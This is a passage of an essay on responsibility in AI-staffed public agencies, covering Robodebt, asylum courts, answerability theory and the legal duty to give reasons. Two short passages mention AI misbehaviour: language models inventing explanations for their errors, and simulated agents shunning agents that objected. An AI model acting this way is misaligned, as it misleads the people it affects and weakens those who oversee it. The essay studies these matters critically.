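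Tracing is harder, because it requires at least one person who understands the system. The treasury official may know what the agents spend, and the doctor may know which medical letters confuse them, while nobody knows how one agent's mistake affects the next. The board members are like the programmers and commanders who each understood part of a weapon. Baum and colleagues' agenda doesn't provide for a person who understands the whole system, but Thompson's overseer could fill that role if the board appointed someone to understand how the agents work together.

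The overseer would need power as well as a title. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) holds that an organization should assign responsibility only where a role has real control, and that separating the two preserves the gap "by design". She should therefore be able to lower an agent's limit, close a channel between agents or halt their work the same day, while the board keeps the power to set the agents' purposes. She wouldn't have to be an expert on each of the 500 agents, but before anyone switches on a sixth checking agent as accurate as the other five, she would have to know that it will raise wrong refusals from about 100 a day to about 121.

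## Whether human-staffed bureaucracies ever met the standard

Few ministries employ anyone who could say how many more people the ministry would wrongly refuse if it added a sixth checking desk. Defenders of AI-staffed organizations can fairly ask why an agency run by AI agents needs such a person. Their parity argument rests on the premises that we accept ministries and firms staffed by people, and that these organizations fail the tracking and tracing conditions, often badly. If both premises are true, failing the conditions can't be enough to condemn an AI-staffed organization that does no worse, and applying the standard to AI means requiring something that nobody ever required of people.

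Either premise could be wrong. Human offices may meet the two conditions better than their reputation suggests, or we may tolerate their failures only because something else about human staff makes up for them.

### Judges who decide like cases differently

"Street-Level Bureaucracy", a 1980 book by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, gives the classic reason to expect poor tracking. Police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly have more cases than they can handle properly, and their rules don't settle many of those cases. So they develop shortcuts about whom to believe and which files can wait, and those shortcuts become the policy the public experiences. Under a single benefit scheme, the treatment claimants receive can vary from clerk to clerk.

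American asylum courts make it possible to measure how much a decision depends on who makes it. In many cases a clerk picks the judge at random, so judges in the same court should see broadly similar claims. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag concluded in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that the outcome depends to a large extent on which official decides. They also found that an applicant's chances varied strongly with whether she had a lawyer and with the judge's gender and previous career. A lawyer may bring out facts that matter, but the judge's gender has nothing to do with the claim.

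Judges in the same immigration court still differ widely in how often they grant asylum. According to TRAC (2025), a nonprofit project that publishes data on the immigration courts, one San Francisco judge granted asylum in 97.1 percent of cases over the six years to August 2025, and another in the same court granted it in 4.8 percent. In New York in 2007, TRAC found one judge who denied 91.6 percent of claims and another who denied 9.5 percent.

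Suppose the two San Francisco judges had decided the same 1,000 cases at their usual rates. One would have granted asylum in 971 and the other in 48, so they would have disagreed about at least 923. The reasons for granting asylum do sometimes fail to settle a case, as Kozlovski argues reasons do elsewhere, but hardly in nine cases out of ten. When the agency tests its agents, changing the claimant's surname should not affect the decision, yet changing the judge here would have reversed the great majority of decisions.

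The judges probably disagree less than the 92-point gap suggests. Their caseloads differ in the kinds of case and the share of applicants in detention, and national grant rates changed so much during those six years that a judge who sat only in the later ones would look harsher. Still, caseloads would have to be very different to explain a gap that large, so the parity argument has good evidence on tracking.

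TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94.1 percent of asylum claims in June 2026. Judges have less room to differ when they deny nearly every claim, so the courts may be becoming more consistent. But a court could be perfectly consistent by denying every claim, without its decisions depending on anything about the applicants.

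The change also shows that people can redirect a body like this, though the courts lost many judges in the process. Within two years, they lost the equivalent of 38 percent of the 735 immigration judges in post at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, some of them fired. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that the president removed judges with high grant rates, which he could not do to ordinary federal judges. TRAC also followed 130 judges who stayed and decided cases throughout the 2021 to 2026 fiscal years. Three-quarters of them were denying a larger share by the end, with an average rise of 33 percentage points. Fear of dismissal can't explain all of that, because grant rates had already fallen from over 50 percent to 32 percent under the previous president, and policies and caseloads changed as well.

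### How a large benefits agency can be directed

Asylum judges may be an unfair example, since they are supposed to decide each case independently. In "Bureaucratic Justice" (1983), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw studied the American Social Security Administration, which decides whether people are too disabled to work and is much closer to the example agency. He thought that appeals to the courts did little to steer it, and that its managers could do far more with detailed instructions, training and checks on samples of finished decisions. The agency also used tables in which officials looked up a claimant's age, education, work experience and remaining physical capacity, and in many cases the table gave the answer.

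Mashaw called the ideal behind such methods bureaucratic rationality, which means carrying out the legislature's programme accurately and at a reasonable cost. He defended it against two rival ideals, one in which a professional treats each claimant as a client who needs help, and another in which something like a court weighs what each claimant deserves. A sensible director would also use his favoured methods on 500 agents, writing down the purpose, sampling the decisions and correcting what goes wrong.

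So human offices can track a purpose reasonably well when somebody works at it, and not all of them behave like the ones Lipsky described. The methods have limits, though. Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an administrative law context*, compares asylum hearings with disability hearings and describes attempts to reform the latter as an "unhappy history". Also, an office that reliably follows instructions will follow bad ones.

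### The Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits overpaid to people who had under-reported their wages. Its software took a person's yearly earnings from the tax office, divided them by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with what she had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked her to prove that she had not hidden income. If she couldn't, it demanded repayment.

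Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Her tax record shows $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the software calculates that she failed to declare $1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. It would produce the same result for someone who really had earned $1,000 every fortnight and concealed it. Both get the same letter, and unless the honest claimant can find her old payslips, both get the same demand. This is a clear failure of tracking. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the method was inaccurate and didn't comply with social security law, which required the department to work out income differently.

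None of this required AI. The software did simple arithmetic, and people designed, approved and defended the scheme. But the automation mattered. The briefing to the minister projected 866,857 checks, more than officials could have done by hand, and savings of about $1 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from the next government, counts more than 500,000 victims. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's view that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did."

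Several people knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to the minister in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. The proposal that reached the cabinet's budget committee in March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

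The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains part of what happened in between. It concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately told policy officials that the scheme would not use averaging, though he knew averaging would be central to it. Serena Wilson, a senior official on the policy side, accepted the department's assurances and later discovered it had broken them. She intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, when he looked into the scheme in early 2017. In April he found the scheme consistent with the law.

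### What the tribunal rulings changed

Recipients could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases, going back to 2016, the tribunal was not satisfied that the averaged debts were accurate. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts had no legal basis. He held that recipients did not have to produce payslips to disprove a debt the department had not established.

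The people who had appealed benefited, but everyone else kept receiving letters. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in the next government said that his predecessors could have appealed against the rulings or changed the policy, but instead pretended that the rulings weren't happening. Officials had noticed the choice, and The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) quotes an internal email that warned of opening "Pandora's box" if Human Services didn't appeal against a decision cancelling a debt. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

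People higher up in government ended the practice. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In November, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. In 2020, it settled a class action and cancelled all debts based on averaging.

### Why responsibility was hard to place

In her 1970 book "On Violence", Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and argued that it could be the most tyrannical kind of government, because nobody is left who can be asked to answer for what it does. For years, nobody seemed answerable for Robodebt. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, relied on his department's certification that no change in the law was necessary. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio. The budget committee met for four to six hours at a time over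 six to eight weeks, and its members mostly worked from summaries. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Morrison had no reason to suspect the proposal was misleading.

But Arendt also thought that a trial could turn a cog back into a person, because a defendant who says he was only part of the machine still has to explain why he agreed to be part of it. When an Australian public service inquiry examined officials individually, it did find people to blame. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that the inquiry found 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until 2017, accounted for 12 of those breaches, including a failure to seek legal advice.

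The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate. An inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a second team held hearings over 35 days. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticizes the decision to hear everyone in private. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution, because the most important admissions couldn't be used in a criminal court. A judge in the class action had already described the underlying difficulty, writing that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful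 was "quite another thing".

Robodebt is therefore weaker evidence for the parity argument on tracing than it first appears. There was no responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense, because the harm didn't surprise everyone who had taken reasonable care. At least one official understood how the system would work and was in a position to know that others could hold him responsible for it, which is all the tracing condition literally requires. But he hid what he knew, and the people with authority to stop the scheme relied on what others told them. A human bureaucracy can satisfy the condition and still take more than ten years to establish who did what. Tracing can prevent harm, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hope it will, only if the person who understands the system is honest and has the power to change it.

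### What human staff supply without a rule

The usual reply to the parity argument is that human staff act as a check on an organization in ways no job description lists. They know the public they serve, may refuse an order that troubles their conscience, talk to journalists, and worry about going to prison. An organization that fails the standard on paper could therefore still be tolerable. Robodebt is a hard test of this reply, because the department had thousands of such people.

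Knowledge of the public was a good way to detect the problem. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had reservations in 2014 about putting the policy forward without testing it. In January 2017, Campbell emailed staff that the way the department assessed income had not changed. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the front line, knew this was wrong and replied that Campbell was "being misled", according to The Canberra Times. The software lacked this knowledge. Files could carry a marker showing that someone was vulnerable, but the markers often lapsed, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

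Detecting the problems didn't get them fixed, however. The New Daily (2024) reports that Campbell's breaches included failing to respond adequately to whistleblowers and creating a culture that kept people from scrutinizing the scheme. Some of the officials who felt silenced left the public service, which may have eased their consciences but also removed objectors from the office.

Heavy press criticism at the end of 2016 had more effect, leading the department to pause the scheme in January 2017, but it resumed averaging in August. A change of personnel helped slowly. Campbell's successor, Renee Leon, raised doubts about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer in 2018, but the Solicitor-General's advice came at least a year later. The public service inquiry also found 13 breaches against Leon.

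People who can be punished have a reason to behave well, but also a reason to conceal it when they have behaved badly. Fear may have kept some officials honest, though cases where nothing went wrong leave no record. According to Johnson (2023), staff who told the Royal Commission that they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal would do so only anonymously, because they feared repercussions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) also records the commissioner's dismay at dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis.

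Numbers matter for these checks. Suppose that each employee of an office independently has a 1 percent chance of going public about a serious wrong. With 500 employees, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

With the example agency's 20 employees, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 18 percent. The 99 percent figure for the larger office is too optimistic, because real colleagues share a boss and a set of worries and so don't decide independently. Robodebt shows that getting someone to listen is much harder than getting someone to speak up, but someone has to speak up first, and in the smaller office that probably won't happen.

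Agents could take over part of this role. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a single agent refused to help a bank target poor households. But 500 agents running on one model may all have the same blind spot, in which case adding more agents barely raises the chance that one will object. In the simulated consultancies, other agents stopped emailing those that did object, and some staff at Human Services had similar experiences.

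Human staff also make an organization slow to change direction. To change the asylum courts, the administration had to lose and replace many of the judges, in public, over many months. A minister with obedient AI agents could make a similar change in an afternoon. That would improve human direction, but it would endanger claimants if the new instruction were unlawful. Human staff's reluctance protects people from bad instructions and delays good ones, and an AI-staffed organization may lose both effects.

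### Lowering the standard, raising it or asking more of AI

Defenders of the parity argument want to lower the standard for AI, and they are right that AI should be compared with the people it replaces. If agents are wrong in 5 percent of refusals and the clerks they replaced were wrong in 15 percent, it would be perverse to bring back the clerks because the agents had missed a threshold of 2 percent. But the argument depends on our accepting human failures, and Australians didn't accept Robodebt once they understood it. The government cancelled the debts and set up a royal commission. An AI-staffed agency that did as badly should expect the same response, and earlier human failures would not excuse it.

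Raising the standard for everyone fits the evidence better. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including attaching any legal advice to a proposal before ministers see it, telling senior officials about important tribunal rulings, and making the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Almost all of the recommendations would help whether people or agents did the work. The anti-corruption commission thought that if someone had first obtained competent independent legal advice, ministers would very likely not have approved the scheme without a change in the law. By February 2026, the government said it had carried out the recommendations on legal advice in budget proposals. There was still no general law on automated decisions in March, when MP Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted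 families* (2026) called for one.

The standard can rise only so far for people. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors preferred better training and stronger, more independent appeals to quotas for asylum judges. In *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the immigration lawyer Stephen Legomsky cautions against drastic responses and thinks we sometimes have to live with inconsistency. Forcing judges to agree could take away their independence, which protects applicants from political pressure.

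AI agents have no judicial independence to lose, and they are easier to test. An agency can rerun 10,000 claims through them overnight with one fact changed, whereas a judge given the same case twice would probably remember it. This is a reason to ask for better tracking from agents than from people, even if human staff provided no informal checks.

The loss of those checks justifies a more specific requirement. An AI-staffed organization shouldn't have to reproduce all of them, since they failed to stop Robodebt for four years, but it should have to replace the ones that worked. The clearest example is the knowledge of staff who dealt with the public. The Royal Commission recommended that senior officials spend some time in front-line jobs. An agency whose AI agents answer all the calls has no such jobs to offer, so it would have to keep a few counters open and have its director work at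 one.

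## Answerability for what an AI-staffed organization does

Answerability requires someone to explain and justify what an organization did, whether or not that person controlled it or was at fault. A director who works at her agency's counter will eventually meet someone whose claim the AI agents wrongly refused. If he asks why he got no money, she can hardly reply that it had nothing to do with her, even though she has never seen his file. In an office that refuses 2,000 claims a day, answerability looks easier to achieve than tracking and tracing.

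### Three kinds of responsibility, or one

Shoemaker (2011) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that people use three different conceptions of moral responsibility. He later developed them in a book, which Talbert (2016) reviews in *Responsibility from the Margins*.

- Attributability concerns her character. If the refusal shows that she is cruel, he may despise her for it.
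- Answerability concerns her judgment. He can ask why she refused him instead of writing to his doctor, which makes sense only if she was capable of seeing the reasons for writing.
- Accountability concerns her regard for him. He may resent her for ignoring his side of the matter, provided she is able to appreciate it. (This is a relation between people, unlike an organization's institutional accountability to an outside body.)

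Someone can be responsible in one of these three senses but not in another. On Shoemaker's view, a psychopath who can't recognize other people's interests as reasons may deserve contempt for his cruelty, but it makes no sense to ask him to justify it.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replied to Shoemaker that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker had compared two stories about a married couple. In one, George ignores Martha's hints and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, and she is privately disappointed. In the other, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thought that George was answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs. Smith thinks that he is answerable for both, because both reflect his judgments, and that the affairs are just worse. If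 Martha finally lost her temper about the carnations, her outburst wouldn't change the kind of responsibility George bears, because neither he nor what he did would have changed.

Smith seems right about George, but an office still has reason to handle a claimant's question separately from his anger, because it can answer the question before anyone knows whether the anger is fair.

Shoemaker and Smith both tie answerability to a person's own judgments, which makes the agency a difficult case because the director never judged the man's claim. But she knows that her agents will wrongly refuse about 100 people tomorrow, and she has decided to keep using them. Both philosophers could hold her answerable for that decision. The harder case is an error that nobody could have foreseen, such as the agents suddenly misreading a form they had always handled correctly in tests.

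### Answering without fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has a theory for such cases. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Shoemaker holds that the driver isn't answerable, because he has no bad judgment to defend or correct. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that he is. On his account of strict moral answerability, a person is answerable for a harm if she meets two conditions:

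- She caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
- She had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Answerability is "strict" when it doesn't require fault. Kiener distinguishes this from strict liability in law, under which a court can punish someone or make her pay even if she took every care. Someone who is strictly answerable has to give an explanation, but she can escape blame by showing that she took care.

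Kiener's argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver had a reason to protect the child. Now that he can't, the next best thing is to face the parents, acknowledge his part in the death and explain what care he took. If he shrugged it off as bad luck, his disrespect would be a further harm. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case, not as a proof. A critic could agree that the driver should face the parents but deny that this is a form of responsibility. For an agency, though, the duty to respond matters more than whether it is called responsibility.

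Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply Kiener's reply to AI agents. The reply is that someone who can't prevent a particular harm may have had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that kind. The director couldn't have stopped a refusal she didn't see, but she is answerable for it because she could decide what the agents should protect and how closely to check them, both before they started work and each time she revised their normative agenda.

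Her answer determines whether anyone may blame her. If she took reasonable precautions, she explains them and is blameless. If she wrote careless instructions or skipped the inspections, she may deserve blame. If the software failed to carry out sound instructions, the supplier must answer as well.

### Whether any responsibility is missing

If Kiener is right, nobody may be to blame for a faultless harm, but usually somebody, and often many people, can be asked to answer for it. He imagines an engineer, Carol, whose car software speeds up on a clear road but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The car crashes because both problems occur at once. Neither person is at fault, yet Kiener holds each of them answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce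 another's.

Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. This creates a dilemma, because victims can't question everyone who contributed, and picking out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. Critics may also object that a gap in blame remains. Kiener asks what blame would add once people could reliably get answers. That is a good reply where nobody did anything wrong, since blaming a careful person would be unfair anyway. But it assumes a workable way to get answers, and his own dilemma shows that this is difficult.

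Daniel Tigard denies the gap for a different reason in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues against both those who would halt AI because of the gap and those who hope to bridge it, since people already hold one another responsible in many ways without full knowledge or control. A dog's owner, for example, may have to answer for a bite that nobody predicted. Vallor and Vierkant accept much of this in *Find the Gap* (2024) but object that he doesn't explain what justifies these practices. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) starts from organizations and reaches a related conclusion, reducing AI's responsibility gap to the older problem of many hands and collective agency.

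Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. When every option sacrifices something important, whoever decides bears a heavy burden, and delegating the choice to a machine could spare people that burden. In the benefits agency, a caseworker might be relieved not to decide which of the 400 doubtful claimants goes without. But someone still chose the policy that the agents apply to those claims, and a gap would be convenient for the minister if she preferred not to defend it. Danaher's argument is a weaker reason to excuse her from that duty than to relieve the caseworker.

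Vallor and Vierkant argue that the usual worries about knowledge and control distract from the real problem, because people often don't know why they acted and may invent reasons when asked. They think holding people responsible is justified because other people's anger, and one's own shame, teach a person to take more care in future. This requires each side to be vulnerable to the other, and a machine isn't vulnerable to the people it harms.

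Vallor and Vierkant compare two misdiagnoses that each leave a patient permanently disabled. In one case, a doctor who knows the patient makes the mistake and can't explain why, even afterwards. In the other, software makes it, and the only professional involved occasionally checks a sample of its results. The doctor may know no more about her own error than the checker does about the software's, but she has to face the patient, and her reputation and livelihood are at risk. The agency's director is much like the checker, since she learns about refusals from a daily sample of 200. By their reasoning, the director's hours at the counter matter because they expose her to the people who suffer from errors, as well as informing her about the errors themselves.

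### What the director must know

Suppose 40 of the agency's 100 daily errors involve medical letters in a foreign language, and the other 60 have no common cause. On a Monday, planted test files reveal the problem with the letters. About 150 claims a day come with such letters. The director could have the letters translated and give those claims to her staff, who would need a total of 15 hours a day at six minutes per claim.

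If she does this at once, she has a good answer for a man the agents refused the Friday before. She can tell him that they misread his letter, that she had tested for failures of this kind without finding this one, that her staff now read such letters themselves, and that he will get his money. Baum and colleagues would call the first part of this answer an excuse, since she admits the result was wrong but denies she deserves blame for it. If she leaves the agents as they are for another 20 working days, they will wrongly refuse 800 more people for the same reason. She can't offer those people the same excuse, even though she won't have seen their files either.

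The 60 other errors require a different answer. She can't claim that they surprised her, because she knew the agents would make about that many. She has to justify using the agents at all, and Shoemaker's account of answerability suggests that she do so by explaining why she chose them over the alternatives. If the clerks the agents replaced got 300 refusals a day wrong, she can say so. She can also say that checking every refusal would take 29 people and that she has 20. This may justify her decision to use the agents, but it doesn't justify refusing this man, who was entitled to the benefit. She still owes him an apology and the money.

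So an apology can be part of an answer. Kiener allows a very short one where the facts are clear, such as "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control." That may be enough from a driver who has had one accident, but it would sound hollow from a director whose agents wrongly refuse 100 people every day. To give a better answer, she must know what the agents relied on in this man's case, how often they make that mistake, which precautions she considered and rejected, and what has changed since. She can find all of this out after he asks if the agents and staff have kept the records.

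The director is still answerable for a decision when she doesn't know why the software made it. Baum and colleagues hold that a person is entitled to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its decision. The director may also have caused her own ignorance. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* borrows Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for a culpable act that leaves a person knowing less. It argues that doctors will be ignorant of something either way, because if they adopt opaque software they lose insight into its diagnoses, and if they refuse it they remain stuck with human error. The director often has an easier choice. If she could have had agents that record the grounds for their decisions but chose ones that record only "not eligible", she can't use the missing grounds as an excuse.

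The volume of refusals is also a problem. Nobody can tell which 100 of the 2,000 refusals are wrong without checking them, so any of the 2,000 people may reasonably ask for an answer. At ten minutes each, answering them all would take 333 hours a day, and her whole staff has 140. If one in ten asks, the answers take about 33 hours, which is manageable. But if the people wrongly refused are no more likely to ask than the others, only ten of them will, and the other 90 will hear nothing more.

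### Answering for agents one can't change

Having to answer for the agents doesn't give the director any power over them. Nobody can redirect the agency during the 60 working days she waits for the supplier to change the agents' criteria, but she can tell each person refused in that time exactly why it happened. She contributed to the refusals by keeping the agents running, and her job obliged her to guard against such refusals, so she meets both of Kiener's conditions. She may be able to justify keeping the agents running, because switching them off would have stopped the correct approvals too.

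A director with excellent records could give excellent answers and change nothing. Baum and colleagues warn that tidy instructions and inspection records can become theatre. Their demand for prompt revisions guards against this, but it is a demand for human direction, which answerability alone doesn't supply.

Answerability gives the director a motive to seek power. If she spends a morning explaining the fixed criteria to people who can't pay their rent, she will probably press the supplier harder. But the future benefits that Vallor and Vierkant expect depend on people being able to improve. Without authority to reroute claims, stop an agent or replace the supplier, the director can improve only how she apologizes.

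### The danger of scapegoats

A standard that doesn't require fault could make it easier to set up a moral crumple zone. The agency could appoint someone to answer for the agents, let her take the public's anger, and change nothing else. Kiener and his co-authors can reply that answerability requires explanation and repair, and leaves the question of blame open until an inquiry establishes fault.

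Their theory does protect the most obvious scapegoat, the employee who signs 100 refusals a day at 50 seconds per file. They reason that people are obligated to guard against a harm only if they have a chance to take precautions against it. She had no such chance, so she can hardly have had the obligation. The people who bought the agents and set the pace of work did have that obligation. She may still have to explain her own part, such as ignoring an obvious warning in a file.

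The director is harder to protect, because in practice people don't separate questions from blame. Smith holds that moral blame always contains a demand for justification, at least implicitly, so a claimant who asks the director why may already be blaming her. Vallor and Vierkant would not want to remove the claimant's anger entirely, since they think anger helps move people to change. The director may learn nothing if answering has no consequences for her, but if the consequences could be ruinous, she has a reason to conceal what went wrong, as officials did during Robodebt. A sensible agency would therefore let claimants question her freely but decide separately, after hearing her answer, whether she deserves a penalty.

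Kiener's idea of taking responsibility helps in choosing who should answer. He thinks that someone who volunteers to answer permits others to question her, so they no longer single her out unjustly. Kiener (2025) develops this idea at book length. A director who accepts the role along with its salary and authority has plausibly given that permission. But a clerk who signs the same undertaking to keep her job has not, and the agency shouldn't be able to transfer the duty to her by contract.

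### Whether an agent could answer for itself

The claimant could also put his question to the agent that refused him. It would probably give a fluent reply, but he couldn't easily tell whether the reply described what had actually produced the refusal. Vallor and Vierkant point out that language models often invent explanations when someone challenges their mistakes. People do this too, so inventing explanations can't be the whole reason for denying that an agent is answerable.

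Opinions differ on what else is missing. The philosopher Gogoshin thinks that reliably behaving according to moral norms is enough for responsible agency. Vallor and Vierkant disagree because responsible agency, as they understand it, is a skill that a person maintains by understanding moral reasons and other people's reactions, and they think today's systems understand neither. Good behaviour alone wouldn't settle whether future systems do. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) argues that some systems can be responsible in the attributability sense, which would allow people to judge an agent by what its conduct shows about it. That is a weaker claim than saying such a system could answer for a refusal.

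An agent can still help a person to answer. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), Tigard considers how demanding answers can keep people connected to the technology that affects them. Better explanations from the software could help with this, though Vallor and Vierkant object that exchanging information leaves out the moral relationship. Kiener similarly distinguishes an answerable person from an eyewitness, who only reports what happened. The agency should treat its agents as witnesses and check their reports against the files.

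If the organization put an agent at the counter in the director's place, the claimant might learn more quickly which letter the agents had misread. The agent could also apologize, but it would lose nothing by doing so, and the director would no longer have to hear what the refusal had done to the claimant.

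## The duty to give reasons in administrative law

The duty to give reasons legally requires a public body to state the grounds for a decision so that others can check it. The body usually has to give claimants its reasons in writing, even though most of them will never question an agent at a counter. Private firms mostly owe no similar duty to customers they turn away, apart from special rules such as those on credit, so the standard suits AI-staffed agencies better than AI-staffed companies.

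Having to write down reasons can stop an official from acting on bad ones. American judges say an opinion "won't write" when they can't find respectable reasons for the result they first favoured and have to think again. Written reasons also help a claimant decide whether to send more evidence or give up, and they give a court something to review. These benefits depend on some connection between the stated reasons and the decision, but a language model can write respectable reasons for almost any result.

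### Holding an agency to its own grounds

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission was considering plans to reorganize a utility company, the company's managers paid about $328,000 for 12,407 of its preferred shares, which would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The Commission found no fraud, but it made the managers give up the shares at cost plus 4 percent interest, explaining that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

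The courts had not gone that far. The Commission's lawyers then argued that its long experience with reorganizations justified a strict rule. The Supreme Court accepted that this might have been a good ground, but held that it could judge the order only on the grounds the Commission had used when it acted. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that this is unusual, because American courts regularly uphold statutes and lower-court judgments for reasons that Congress or the lower court never gave. Agencies are treated differently because the choice of policy belongs to them, and a judge who supplied the missing reason would be making that choice herself.

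Justice Black dissented. He thought the Commission's reasons were already clear and that the Court was only requiring it to "use more words". The later history of the case partly supports him. When it returned in 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Commission had reconsidered, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time upheld the order.

If the example agency refuses a man because he isn't ill enough, Chenery prevents its lawyers from defending the refusal by arguing that he also earns too much. The agency would have to decide the claim again.

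An agency must also connect its grounds to the facts. American courts have applied some version of this duty for over a century, according to *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026). The demanding modern version comes from the State Farm case of 1983, which requires an agency to "examine the relevant data and articulate a satisfactory explanation for its action". The federal road safety agency had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the requirement because most carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that people could detach. The U.S. Supreme Court found this explanation inadequate. The agency had ignored the fact that a passenger too lazy to fasten a manual belt would also leave an automatic one attached. And it had not explained why it did not require belts that nobody could detach, or airbags alone.

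This review has limits. In a 1974 case about trucking licences, the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, and it was willing to uphold a less than ideally clear explanation if they could follow the agency's reasoning. Nor does a good explanation make an unlawful act lawful. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must first decide whether a statute authorized the agency to act, and only then whether it acted reasonably. Robodebt's averaging of incomes would have been unlawful even if officials had explained it perfectly clearly.

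The European Union's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights put a similar duty on the Union's own institutions. The reasons must be clear enough for the person affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it. The institution must normally give them with the decision, not for the first time in court. But the EU courts treat missing reasons and wrong reasons as separate defects, so a clear letter can satisfy the duty even if the reasons in it are mistaken.

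### Whether a refusal without a mind behind it is a decision

These doctrines assume that somebody made a decision, which was the point in dispute in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 as a sum that included interest. The official didn't read the letter before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid the full sum by the deadline. The tax office later said that he still owed most of the interest.

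Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They thought Pintarich had given the letter its natural reading, but that a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. The official had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there had been no decision to cancel it. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

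Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the usual picture of a decision, with a human mind behind it, might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". In his view, a court should ask whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown its letters by pointing to a gap between what an official thought and what the computer printed. Kerr doubted the majority's expectation that such gaps would be rare.

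He has the better argument for an AI-staffed agency, where no official forms a view on any of the 10,000 claims. Requiring a human mental process for every decision would mainly protect the agency, even though it sounds like a demand for human control. A claimant might be unable to obtain reasons for a refusal, because the right to written reasons under Australian law depends on there being a "decision". The agency could also later tell any of the 8,000 people approved each day that it had never decided to pay them.

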